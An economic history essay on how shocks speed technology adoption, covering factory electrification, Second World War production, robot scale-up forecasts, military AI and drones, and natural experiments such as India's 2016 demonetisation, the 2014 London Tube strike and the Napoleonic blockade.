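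Knowledge of how to build electric factories was also scarce. In a well-known 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David argued that industry had to work out the details in many kinds of plant and many places, and in doing so train architects and engineers who could build them. Pethokoukis (2023) quotes the article at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Some utilities tried to supply the missing expertise. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free.

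This makes the delay look less irrational. Electric drive took more than 30 years to dominate American factories if it became usable in 1885, but the lag for unit drive was perhaps ten years if it became usable only when suitable machines and cheap utility power were both available.

### The productivity surge and the end of mass immigration

The table below uses Devine's figures. I obtained the fourth column by subtracting electric motors from total capacity.

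| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Total capacity, million horsepower | Non-electric capacity, million horsepower | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 9.9 | about 9.4 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 18.6 | 13.9 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 29.4 | 13.8 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 43.2 | 9.5 | 322 | 75 |

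For decades, factories had needed more and more capital for each unit of output. Then, between 1919 and 1929, they produced 64% more with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. This acceleration was widespread, occurring in 13 of 14 industry groups.

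David and Wright think electrification is only part of the explanation, though people who retell the story usually stop there. In the decade before 1914, more than a million people a year immigrated to the United States, most of them from Europe. The war cut off this immigration, and laws passed in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

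On this account the two changes reinforced each other. A stoppage did more damage in a factory where materials flowed continuously, so reliable long-term staff were worth more. Unit drive also let individual workers specialise and use more judgement, because each controlled their own source of power. Since firms were building new plants anyway, they could redesign jobs and buildings together. David and Wright say in a companion paper, *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* (1999), that higher wages strongly encouraged new ways of hiring and managing that some industries had begun to adopt before the war. If so, the shock at least partly pulled forward changes that were already under way.

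Capital per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups. It should have risen if firms had mainly been replacing workers with equipment, so the simple form of induced innovation does not seem to fit. Industries that made large gains in output per worker also tended to make large gains in output per unit of capital. Any effect of high wages seems to have come mostly through how firms organised work.

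### Did the shock end the delay?

If the immigration stop sped up the spread of electric motors, the electric share should have climbed faster afterward. It rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 in the following decade. Fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives a speed b of at least 0.18 for 1899–1909 and about 0.12 for each of the next two decades. With a ceiling of 90%, b rises slightly, from 0.13 in the 1910s to 0.15 in the 1920s. Neither version has a sharp break. I see no sign that the immigration stop had much effect on the spread of electric motors.

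But this share includes motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors built into individual machines, and nobody collected comprehensive figures on the second kind, known as unit drive. The shock could therefore have sped up the reorganisation of factories without affecting the share, and the timing of the productivity surge is at least consistent with that.

Britain provides a rough check on the immigration explanation. British and American manufacturing wages rose at almost the same rate between 1913 and 1924, about 4.5% a year relative to wholesale prices, or roughly 60% in all. David and Wright attribute both increases to the worldwide inflation of 1915–20 and the sharp deflation that followed. This suggests that American wages would have risen a good deal even with open borders, which complicates the immigration explanation. The similar rise in wages also came with a much smaller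 productivity gain in Britain than in the United States. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 0.6% before the war.

Britain in the 1920s lacked cheap power from large networks. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. This fits the idea that a shock helps only if it acts on the actual bottleneck, since expensive labour could do little to speed electrification in a factory that had no cheap electricity. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, though, because British industry was also struggling with an overvalued pound and lost export markets, and David and Wright think American schools were better at producing the kind of worker the new factories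 needed.

Japan had electrified its factories even more completely than the United States by 1930, without a halt in immigration to push it. By one set of estimates, its manufacturing productivity growth rose from 2.2% a year to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back. An older set shows slow growth in that decade, so the Japanese surge is less certain than the American one. Many Japanese workshops were too small for steam and had no old power system to write off. A Swedish trust drove Japanese matches out of foreign markets in the 1920s, and large companies set out to dominate the home market. Small match factories survived by buying German machines that ran on small electric motors. The motors were already available, and the threat gave the owners a reason to buy them.

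David and Wright suggest, based on the contrast with Japan, that the First World War may have delayed unit drive in the United States by disrupting industrial investment, which left more catching up to do in the 1920s. If so, the war first slowed adoption and then encouraged it through its effect on wages. The net effect on timing could have been close to zero.

### More and less exposed areas

National comparisons cannot separate the effects of the immigration laws from those of other events in the 1920s. Comparing places within the United States comes closer to doing so, because the quotas restricted some nationalities much more than others, so they had a larger effect on towns where the most restricted groups had settled. Ran Abramitzky, Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and colleagues used this natural experiment in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (2023).

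They found that in the cities, Americans from elsewhere in the country and immigrants from Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas did not cover, replaced the missing Europeans. American-born workers in areas that lost immigrants did not gain income relative to those in less exposed areas. Farmers in exposed areas, by contrast, shifted towards methods that used more capital. Mining, which had relied heavily on immigrants, shrank.

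For factories, this weakens the claim that closing the border forced employers to modernise, since an employer who can hire from the next state has not really run out of workers. The farm result fits that claim much better. But comparing regions can't detect a wage rise that spreads across the whole country, as could happen if workers from Alabama filled vacancies in Detroit and labour became scarcer in Alabama too. So the study is evidence against a strong local effect in the cities, but it can't rule out the national one that David and Wright have in mind.

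### Waiting for old factories to wear out

David argued that most of the delay occurred because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Devine likewise found that few manufacturers would write off installed equipment early, and that utilities had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings. One shoe factory in Maine was still using line shafts in 1962.

Suppose an old factory costs 100 a year to run, of which 70 is wages. A new electric factory with the same output costs 80 a year to run, of which 56 is wages, plus 25 a year to pay for the building and equipment. The total is 105, so the owner keeps the old factory. Once the old factory wears out, the owner has to pay for a new one of either type. If a replacement of the old type also costs 25 a year, its total is 125 against 105 for the electric one, and the owner builds the electric one without any external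 shock.

If wages rise by 60% while the old factory is still sound, it costs 142 a year to run, while the electric one costs about 139, including the building. The owner therefore scraps a working factory and adopts electric power early. So the two explanations differ over whether owners in the 1920s were replacing worn-out factories or ones that could have run for years longer.

Non-electric horsepower in factories hardly changed between 1909 and 1919, as firms added electric motors without, on balance, getting rid of steam. It then fell by almost a third in the 1920s. Owners may have scrapped old plant because labour had become too expensive, or the equipment may have reached the end of its working life. The second explanation is plausible because the 4.3 million horsepower that disappeared is close to the 4.5 million that factories had added between 1899 and 1909, and equipment from those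 years would have been at least 20 years old by 1929. Without records of the age of what owners scrapped, I don't think we can tell from these figures which explanation is right.

The wearing out of old plants doesn't easily explain why almost every industry improved in the same decade, unless they had all built their plants at about the same time. A common cause would explain it better. Higher wages and cheaper power are both candidates, and they arrived within a few years of each other. Ford's moving assembly line and new continuous processes in the chemical industry were also spreading in this period.

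My best guess is that cheap power and the gradual retirement of old plant account for most of the spread of motors, and that high wages pushed firms to get more out of them. The immigration stop was one cause of the high wages, but probably not the only one. The case that a shock ended a 40-year delay is weaker than it first appears. The more modest claim that the shock raised the payoff from a technology firms were adopting anyway is reasonably well supported, although nobody has measured how large that effect was.

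### How much of this carries over to AI

David's article compared the computers of 1990 with the electric motors of 1900, and the productivity boom of the later 1990s made the comparison look prescient. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, cautioned that the history could show it was too early to be disappointed by computers, but not that a surge must come or when. The same is true for AI, where the analogy also has some specific weak points.

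The most obvious difference is that an office can adopt AI without putting up a new building or tearing out old equipment. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, attribute the rapid uptake of AI partly to its running on existing digital infrastructure and to people being able to use it by typing or speaking. (Anthropic sells AI systems, but this point is hard to dispute.) AI does need enormous new data centres, but these are the equivalent of the power stations, and adopters pay for them through usage fees. The obstacle that David thought most important, a large stock of serviceable old plant, is therefore much weaker for AI.

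Price may also matter less for AI than it did for electrification. Falling power rates helped start the last phase of electrification, but Appel and colleagues found that Anthropic's business customers were not very sensitive to the price of a task. The tasks these customers gave Anthropic's models most often tended to be the more expensive ones. The evidence covers only firms that were already paying, so it is weak evidence about firms that had stayed away.

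Other parts of the analogy hold. Giving employees a chatbot without changing any procedures is a lot like connecting a motor to the old line shaft. It saves something, but the larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Appel and colleagues report that complex uses depend on supplying a model with the right information, and they suggest that some firms will first need costly work on their data and organisation. The need for similar complementary investment delayed the spread of unit drive.

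AI could be harder to adopt than the electric motor was in one respect. A steam engine eventually wears out, and its owner then has to choose a replacement. I think this drove much of the switch to electric factories, but it may do little to speed the adoption of AI, because an approval process or a filing system can last as long as the firm does.

On the other hand, AI might speed up its own diffusion by doing some of the work that skilled people did in the past to figure out how to use a new technology. Appel and colleagues credit this observation to the economist Anton Korinek. Electric motors could not help design the factories that used them. If AI does this work on a large scale, its adoption would not face a lasting shortage of expertise like the shortage of experienced architects and engineers that David described. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start,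 as new plants did around unit drive, and older firms would then face pressure from competitors even without an external shock.

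## Wartime mobilisation: what governments sped up and what they could not

The immigration stop of 1914–24 affected American factories indirectly, through wages. In the Second World War, the federal government acted on them directly and with far more money. Ilzetzki's working paper *Learning by Necessity* (2023) puts government consumption and investment at 9% of national output at the start of the war and 44% in 1945. If outside pressure can shorten adoption lags at all, it should have done so during the war.

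### The tools of mobilisation

Governments began by guaranteeing purchases. Most aircraft contracts repaid the manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft. The law eventually capped markups at 4%, and most aircraft makers earned thinner margins than they did before or after the war, so high profits can't explain why they expanded. Manufacturers had little reason to wait because the contracts removed most of the risk of a loss.

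Firms still hesitated to build factories that would be useless once the orders stopped. The government therefore paid for many plants itself, mostly through its Defense Plant Corporation, and leased them to manufacturers. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that government-owned plant added 8% to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944.

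Money alone could not speed up production when contractors needed the same scarce materials, such as aluminium. Officials at first gave urgent orders a priority rating, but so many orders received the top rating that it became of little use. From 1943 they rationed steel, copper and aluminium by quantity. They had also halted civilian car production in February 1942, which left car companies with idle factories and a strong reason to switch to other products.

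The government also pressed companies to pool patents. Oil and rubber companies pooled theirs for synthetic rubber as Japan cut off the natural supply. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that American output of synthetic rubber then grew more than fourfold a year, although building the industry took four years.

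Finally, the government suspended rules. Procurement officers could negotiate contracts without competitive bids, and the Justice Department tolerated cooperation between competitors that it might otherwise have prosecuted.

### Penicillin and aircraft

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but in 1941 Howard Florey's team at Oxford could still make only enough for a few patients. British drug companies were too busy with other war work to help much, so at first the war slowed the drug's development. That summer, Florey took the drug to the United States. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Illinois found that the mould grew much better in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, and later found a more productive strain on a melon.

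The War Production Board picked about 20 companies to make penicillin, gave them priority for scarce equipment and had them exchange technical information. The government financed some of the plants and bought most of the output. The main technical advance was to grow the mould throughout large tanks instead of on the surface of a liquid in flasks. Pfizer, which already knew how to make other chemicals by fermentation in tanks, opened a big penicillin plant in Brooklyn in March 1944.

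| Year | US military aircraft (approximate) | Multiple of previous year | US penicillin, billion units | Government-owned plant as a share of private manufacturing capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,200 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.7 | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 | – | 8% |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 | almost none | 27% |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 | 21 | 41% |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 | 1,663 | 50% |
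| 1945 | 50,000 | 0.5 | about 6,800 | – |

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft during the war. Economists who studied the question thought the country lacked the capacity, but it built almost twice that number in 1944 alone. Growth in output slowed that year, partly because the military was trimming its orders, and the number of aircraft does not reflect a shift towards bigger ones. Penicillin production grew about 300-fold in two years, but from almost nothing.

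Wartime pressure did not speed up every technology. American and British chemists also tried to synthesise penicillin during the war, which could have made fermentation tanks unnecessary. Despite generous funding and hundreds of researchers, they failed. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did not succeed until 1957. Fermentation was an existing industrial method that needed improving and scaling up, whereas nobody yet knew how to synthesise penicillin.

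### Did the orders make aircraft plants better?

Aircraft plants became much more productive. By Ilzetzki's figures, hours worked and floor space each peaked at about 2.5 times their January 1942 levels, while the number of aircraft produced grew about 3.5-fold.

The traditional explanation is learning by doing, the idea that producers improve by gaining experience. The US Air Force planned its production on the rule that the labour needed for the Nth airframe of a given type is proportional to N^(-1/3), which means that labour per airframe falls by about 21% each time cumulative output doubles. If experience causes all of this fall, a government can make almost anything cheaper by ordering a lot of it.

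But the military preferred to buy from plants it expected to deliver. A plant that was already efficient received more orders and so gained more experience, even if its staff learned nothing from the extra aircraft. Ilzetzki found that the production lines with the most cumulative output in May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. In a standard learning-by-doing regression, lines that gained more experience were also ahead during the year before they gained it, and if anything they lost ground afterwards.

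The published version, Ilzetzki (2024), avoids the problem by using changes in demand that came from military strategy. Demand for transport aircraft rose when the fighting moved to the Pacific islands and Italy. Demand for fighters rose in 1943, as commanders realised that bombers needed escorts. That August, 60 of 376 bombers were lost in a raid on Schweinfurt, which was beyond the escorts' range. These events were unrelated to how well each factory was run. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft, and measured how the line's productivity responded. The data come from monthly reports that every manufacturer had to file, many of them unused since the war. They cover 61 plants and 83 models.

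Extra demand raised productivity. The 2023 working paper estimates the gain at about a third of 1% within a year for each additional 1% of demand. After a rise in demand, productivity grew 60 to 100% faster in plants that started the war with above-median use of their capacity than in other plants. The published article also finds the gains mainly in plants with tight capacity, a pattern Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity".

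The likely reason is that a plant working one shift can meet extra orders by adding another, but a plant already running most of the day and night needs a better method. Longer hours don't explain the gains, because the median plant's capacity use peaked at the end of 1942 and fell through 1943 as output surged.

Plants under pressure moved from building aircraft almost by hand to production lines with standard designs and interchangeable parts, although Ilzetzki calls the evidence for this only suggestive. Within six months of a rise in demand, plants near capacity had outsourced about 10% of their production hours to feeder plants, while the others outsourced no more than before. Managers also tried to improve conditions and morale, and absenteeism rose less where workers were already working long hours.

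The war led aircraft makers to adopt the moving assembly line. Car makers had used it for almost 30 years, but a company that made a few dozen aircraft to each customer's specification had no use for it. Wartime orders were large enough to make the method worthwhile, and the military agreed to buy standard models and modify them later.

The estimates become too noisy after about a year to show whether the gains lasted. The check in Ilzetzki's 2024 appendix that allows for plant age also relies on a weak instrument, with an F-statistic of 3 when researchers usually want at least 10. Some of the apparent effect of tight capacity may therefore come from older and newer plants responding differently.

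### Productivity in the rest of manufacturing

Field (2023) argues in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that American manufacturing as a whole became less productive. Comparisons between aircraft plants can't reveal this, because they miss losses that all the plants shared and losses that occurred elsewhere. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948. Field estimates that it fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, which would mean that by the end of the war factories were producing nearly a fifth less with the same labour and capital.

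Field's explanation is that the war forced factories to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products. Firms hoarded materials, and shortages repeatedly interrupted production. Most of what people learned also applied only to goods that the country stopped making before the war ended or soon after.

Falling unit costs can hide such a loss. Suppose a plant makes B-24 bombers more and more cheaply, then retools for the B-29, whose cost starts much higher and then also falls. The plant's costs are falling almost the whole time, but it isn't necessarily more productive at the end than at the start. That depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average and could fly further with a larger load, but those improvements never had a market price. Government statisticians at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat.

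This problem makes Field's wartime figures uncertain, and the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of the argument. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is safer because both were essentially peacetime years. Productivity fell between them, but this seems to reflect a large stock of plant, much of it specialised for war goods, more than any loss of skill. Manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year, and Field gives capital a weight of 0.3, so its growth takes about two percentage points a year off productivity growth. If factories had produced the same output without the extra capital, productivity would have risen by about 0.6% a year, still much more slowly than in the 1930s.

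Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Aircraft plants with more orders than they could handle adopted better methods, while mobilisation disrupted the rest of the economy. If those methods had quickly spread to civilian factories, some of the benefit should have appeared by 1948, but it is hard to find in Field's figures.

### Invention and civilian use

The case for lasting benefits is stronger for research than for production. During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to work on military problems, including radar and medicine. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the inventions OSRD funded and found that the money helped create clusters of technology companies around the country, with more new high-tech firms and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. One example, given in the American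 Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, is Route 128 outside Boston, the leading American technology district before Silicon Valley.

Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence to self-reinforcing growth, in which inventors and firms attract more inventors and firms. That would explain how a few years of spending could have effects 30 years later. It also means some of Boston's gain may have come at the expense of places that researchers left, so the national effect could be smaller than the local one.

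An invention from a cluster can still take decades to reach ordinary homes and businesses. Radar research improved the magnetron, a device that generates microwaves, and Raytheon, a company near Boston, sold the first microwave oven in 1947, but only about a quarter of American households owned one by 1986. Early ovens were the size of a refrigerator and very expensive, and the wartime programme had created no incentive to make them small and cheap.

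Penicillin reached civilians much faster. American pharmacies could sell it freely from March 1945, and the price of a dose fell from about $20 in 1943 to about 55 cents in 1946. Doctors needed little new equipment or training to use it, patients often improved within days, and civilians wanted the same product the army had bought. Few wartime products had all these advantages. Bomber plants, for example, had no civilian customers, although some of their managers may have carried useful habits into their next jobs.

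The war clearly brought forward the mass production of penicillin, but we don't know by how much. Florey's team began work before the fighting started, and American companies were already interested by 1941.

### Could car factories make a billion robots?

People who forecast the effects of AI use this history to estimate how quickly industry could build robots once software can control them well. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd bases an estimate on the total weight of cars produced worldwide. About 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each is 135 billion kg, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If conversion wastes half the capacity, car factories could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might be possible in under five years, but presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and warns that it could take much longer. Without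 converted factories, production would have to double every year for about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compared this with wartime aircraft production. His rough impression was that aircraft output rose tenfold in one or two years and then doubled annually, and he suggested that robot output might grow tenfold every year and reach a billion in five years. Aircraft output grew much more slowly than tenfold a year, rising about ninefold from 1939 to 1941 and 44-fold from 1939 to 1944. The same growth would raise robot output from 10,000 a year to about 440,000 after five years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the military stopped wanting more aircraft, but a billion is more than 2,000 times 440,000.

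Weight may also be the wrong measure of a factory's capacity. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for a car factory. By floor space, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. The estimate for robots depends on the production target of a single early factory, so better designs could raise it. But it fits an objection from several of Todd's readers that a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car.

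The supply of parts is the tighter limit at first. A humanoid needs precision gears called reducers at its main joints, and Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think strong demand could raise the number to between 5 and 15 million by 2030. One of Todd's readers thought the precision engineering would take 20 years to scale up. Another suggested that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times current world lithium production.

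Another objection is that a machine working day and night wears out quickly. One reader reckoned that a car driven that hard would need repairs costing 220% of its purchase price. If a $10,000 robot needed that much every year, repairs would add about $2.50 to each hour of work, which is far more than Todd allows for but still well below wages in rich countries. The shortage of people to do the repairs could be a bigger problem than the cost.

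Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after several shocks. American fighter output, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. They conclude that shocks in the most comparable cases raised the annual growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The war in Ukraine raised the multiple for small attack drones only from 1.11 to 1.32. That is a factor of about 1.2, below the range, although drones are the closest of these products to a robot. Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if demand rose sharply at the end of 2027. They assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion.

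Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, drops that assumption and describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots, doubling their number in about a year. In the third, very small machines might double their number in days or weeks. The estimate for robots is based on American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half its physical capital. That implies a doubling time of two years, which the paper shortens to allow for better management by AI.

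Wartime experience applies most directly to the first stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that bringing average firms up to the level of the best would produce about a threefold gain. Aircraft makers also had good methods available before 1940, but they adopted them when they had both huge orders and too little capacity, so better advice alone might not be enough. The estimate for the second stage leaves out resource limits for simplicity, but material shortages were a large part of why the war economy was inefficient. AI could plan around some shortages, but it would still have to wait for mines and parts factories to expand.

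All these scenarios also assume that robots can already do the work. In 1940 American factories could start from working aircraft designs, while Todd describes today's robots as having barely a toddler's dexterity. Large orders for today's robots could produce many machines with few uses.

### Drones and AI in today's armed forces

Ukraine has come closer to a true mobilisation. Production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, passed 2 million a year, according to Denain and Rivière. It began in small workshops rather than conventional factories, and because the drones need so little complementary investment, makers could expand without first taking years to put up buildings. Software has followed, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes programs that select targets and direct unmanned forces as already in use in both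 Ukraine and Russia.

American forces are adopting similar technology, though their need is less urgent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already used Maven, a digital map and control system made by Palantir. The Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding, a mild form of the guaranteed purchase. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, had more than 800,000 users within weeks of its launch in December 2025. That figure does not show how heavily they used it.

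The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Congress may not appropriate the full amount, and buying drones is probably easier than reorganising the forces that will use them.

The Pentagon has changed its arrangements for the latter several times in a year. In July 2026 it put the group's work under a new manager for all unmanned systems. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November requires the command to begin operating on 1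 October 2027. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

If the command opens on time, that will be more than five and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American units were using drones long before that, so the gap doesn't measure how long they took to start using them. It does suggest that a rich military can still need years to reorganise around a technology after watching it change a war it isn't fighting in.

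There is little sign so far that military adoption has spread to civilian use. Most technology transfer has gone the other way, from civilian to military use. Ukrainian workshops built their first attack drones largely from hobbyists' parts, and an official quoted by GovCIO Media describes the Pentagon as bringing in commercial AI. Civilian drones could eventually benefit from cheaper motors and from navigation that works without satellite signals, because farmers and delivery companies want those too. Advances in warheads would not help these users, and they must still follow aviation rules that an army at war can ignore. But the research clusters that Gross and Sampat studied developed over decades, so the lack of civilian results by late 2026 is only weak evidence about the long run.

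## Natural experiments: sudden shortages of cash, transport, imports and labour

Even complete wartime records cannot show how penicillin or drones would have spread without a war. A natural experiment partly addresses this problem by providing a comparison group.

Suppose a government campaign for a payment app and a shortage of cash begin in the same month. The share of shops using the app rises from 2% to 12% in districts where cash nearly ran out, and from 2% to 8% in districts where it did not. The campaign and any existing trend affected both groups, so they can explain the six-point rise that both groups share. The other four points in the districts that nearly ran out of cash are the estimated effect of the shortage. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that app use would have risen equally in both groups without the shortage. Researchers usually check whether app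 use followed the same trend in both groups before the shortage began.

The method can also miss part of the effect. If the shortage made shopkeepers everywhere curious about the app, the six common points include the resulting adoption.

### India's missing banknotes

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. People had until the end of December to deposit their old notes at a bank. But the central bank had printed few new notes, to keep the plan secret, so people could not withdraw as much as they deposited. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November and kept falling in December. The shortage was essentially over by February 2017.

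People could still use the money in their bank accounts, so the shock affected only cash payments. Crouzet and colleagues obtained weekly records for about a million shops from the country's largest mobile-wallet company. Shopkeepers needed a phone and a bank account to accept mobile payments, and small shops paid no fees. The number of transactions grew by more than 150% in the first week and by around 100% a week over the first month. Apart from a small dip in February, it did not fall when cash became available again.

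The government was promoting electronic payments at the same time, so we cannot tell from this national jump what effect the shortage had. To separate the two, Crouzet and colleagues compared districts with different access to new notes. Certain bank branches, called currency chests, receive cash from the central bank and distribute it locally. People could get new notes sooner in districts where banks with a chest held most of the deposits. The researchers therefore measured a district's exposure to the shortage as the share of deposits held by banks without one. More exposed districts saw a bigger surge in deposits at the end of 2016, as expected if people were handing in old notes and could not get new ones. These districts were also more rural and had less money in the bank, so the researchers adjusted for such differences.

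A district with exposure one standard deviation above average had a 55% larger increase in the value of wallet payments and a 20% larger increase in the number of shops using the wallet. The gap first appeared in November and was still there the following spring. Most of the effect came from the two-fifths of districts with the highest exposure, and milder shortages made little difference.

The number of new shops joining each month also stayed higher in the exposed districts after cash had returned, which points to network effects and not just sunk costs. If network effects were at work, districts near existing users should also have gained most. Before the shortage, use of the wallet was concentrated in nine hubs, including Delhi, Mumbai and Bangalore. Among districts in the same state, the increase in the value of payments was 19% smaller for each extra 50 kilometres from the nearest hub.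 Distance from a hub did not predict the uptake of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, which suggests that the pattern doesn't just reflect a greater liking for new technology near big cities.

Shopkeepers learning about the wallet from each other probably mattered less, because shops that already used it in October had little left to learn, yet their transactions doubled by May. The researchers also surveyed about 430 people who had taken up electronic payments during the shortage. About 75% said an important reason was that the shops or customers they dealt with had started using them, while 44% said they had learned about them from friends and family.

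Crouzet and colleagues estimated the size of network effects by fitting a tipping-point model to the data. The share of shops using the wallet rose by about 6.5 percentage points by the end of May. In the model, it would have risen by about three points less without network effects, and would have been falling by then, so they attribute 45% of the response to network effects. This estimate depends on how long the shortage affected people's view of cash. If the effect lasted almost three times as long as they assumed, the estimate drops to about 25%.

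The gains are also very uneven across districts. In the model, a shop earns 2.6% less with the wallet than with cash if no other shop uses it, and 3.6% more if they all do, so it breaks even when about 42% of shops use the wallet. Simulated adoption after three years is 6.4 percentage points higher on average, with a standard deviation across districts of 18.6 points. Such a wide spread around a small average implies that a minority of districts tipped into widespread use and most changed little.

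The length of the shortage mattered a great deal. In the model, if the shortage had been half as severe, the gain would have been 4.5 points instead of 6.5. If the central bank had replaced the notes as quickly as it intended, ending 90% of the shortage in one month instead of three, the gain would have been only about one point. The milder but longer shock described in the theory section, which raises long-run adoption by 20%, has the same total shortfall of cash, so that gain comes entirely from spreading the shortfall over more time. Crouzet and colleagues say in their introduction that the longer shock would also have made adoption more even across districts. In their table, however, the spread is slightly larger, at 19.9 points, although it is smaller relative to the higher average. These results are all simulations, and the model fits the observed differences between districts less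 well than it fits the averages.

The shortage did much less to spread debit cards. People who already had a card used it more, but the number of new cards did not clearly jump. A shop needs a terminal to accept cards and pays a fee on each transaction, which may be why so few people took them up. The shortage also led households in exposed districts to cut their spending for a time, and Crouzet and colleagues do not argue that the policy was worth it.

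### Two days of closed stations

In India, people could see the point of the wallet once others had it, whereas London commuters in 2014 seem simply not to have known of a better route. A strike closed 171 of the 270 Underground stations for some or all of 5 and 6 February. Larcom and colleagues tracked 18,113 regular commuters through their electronic fare cards and compared those who left their usual route during the strike with those who kept to it.

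The estimates cover commuters who had made an identical journey every morning before the strike. On 14 February, the share travelling by a different route was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed route during the strike than among those who had not. The difference is 2.6 points if the affected group is defined as commuters whose usual station had closed. The higher figure may include people inclined to vary their journey anyway, and the lower one leaves out people whose connecting station had closed, so the true effect could well lie between the two. On either estimate, the great majority went back to their old route.

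The effect tended to be stronger around stations where the Underground's schematic map distorts distances most, which supports the idea that poor information had kept people on worse routes. After the strike, commuters who had changed route cut their journey times by about 20 seconds more than the others did, on a journey of 32 minutes. They had lost about 4.5 minutes each way on both strike days, or 18 minutes in all. By saving 40 seconds a day, they would recover that time in 27 working days on average, if the new habits lasted. The data cannot show whether the habits lasted, because they end six working days after the stations reopened.

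Larcom and colleagues calculate that not trying the better routes earlier would have made sense only if a one-day trial cost a commuter more than £380. They value time at more than twice the average London wage after tax. At the wage itself, the threshold falls to roughly £150, which is still a lot for one unfamiliar journey. Their conclusion that people experiment too little therefore still holds, at least for choices as easy to reverse as this one.

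### A decade of expensive British yarn

Learning to run a cotton mill takes longer than learning a train route. In 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies (machines that spin several threads at once) and Britain had about 18,000. The French state had already paid for British machines and at least 100 foreign workers to build more, and French mill owners had recruited English engineers. Even so, when Napoleon's blockade began, French machine-spun yarn in Paris cost at least twice as much as British yarn in London.

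Napoleon closed the ports of Europe to British goods in 1806, after three years of war had already disrupted trade in the north. He aimed to weaken Britain, but the blockade also protected French spinners from British competition, and it protected those in the north much more than those in the south. Smugglers lost their short routes across the Channel but could still bring goods into the south through Gibraltar and Malta.

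In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each department, or administrative district, of the French Empire. During the Napoleonic blockade, the average route lengthened from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055. Between 1803 and 1812, the empire's spinning capacity grew from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. Growth was most striking along the Channel, while firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt. A department at the 75th percentile of protection from British competition gained more spindles per head than one at the 25th, and the difference was about equal to the average department's spindles per head in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British trade, showed no such pattern.

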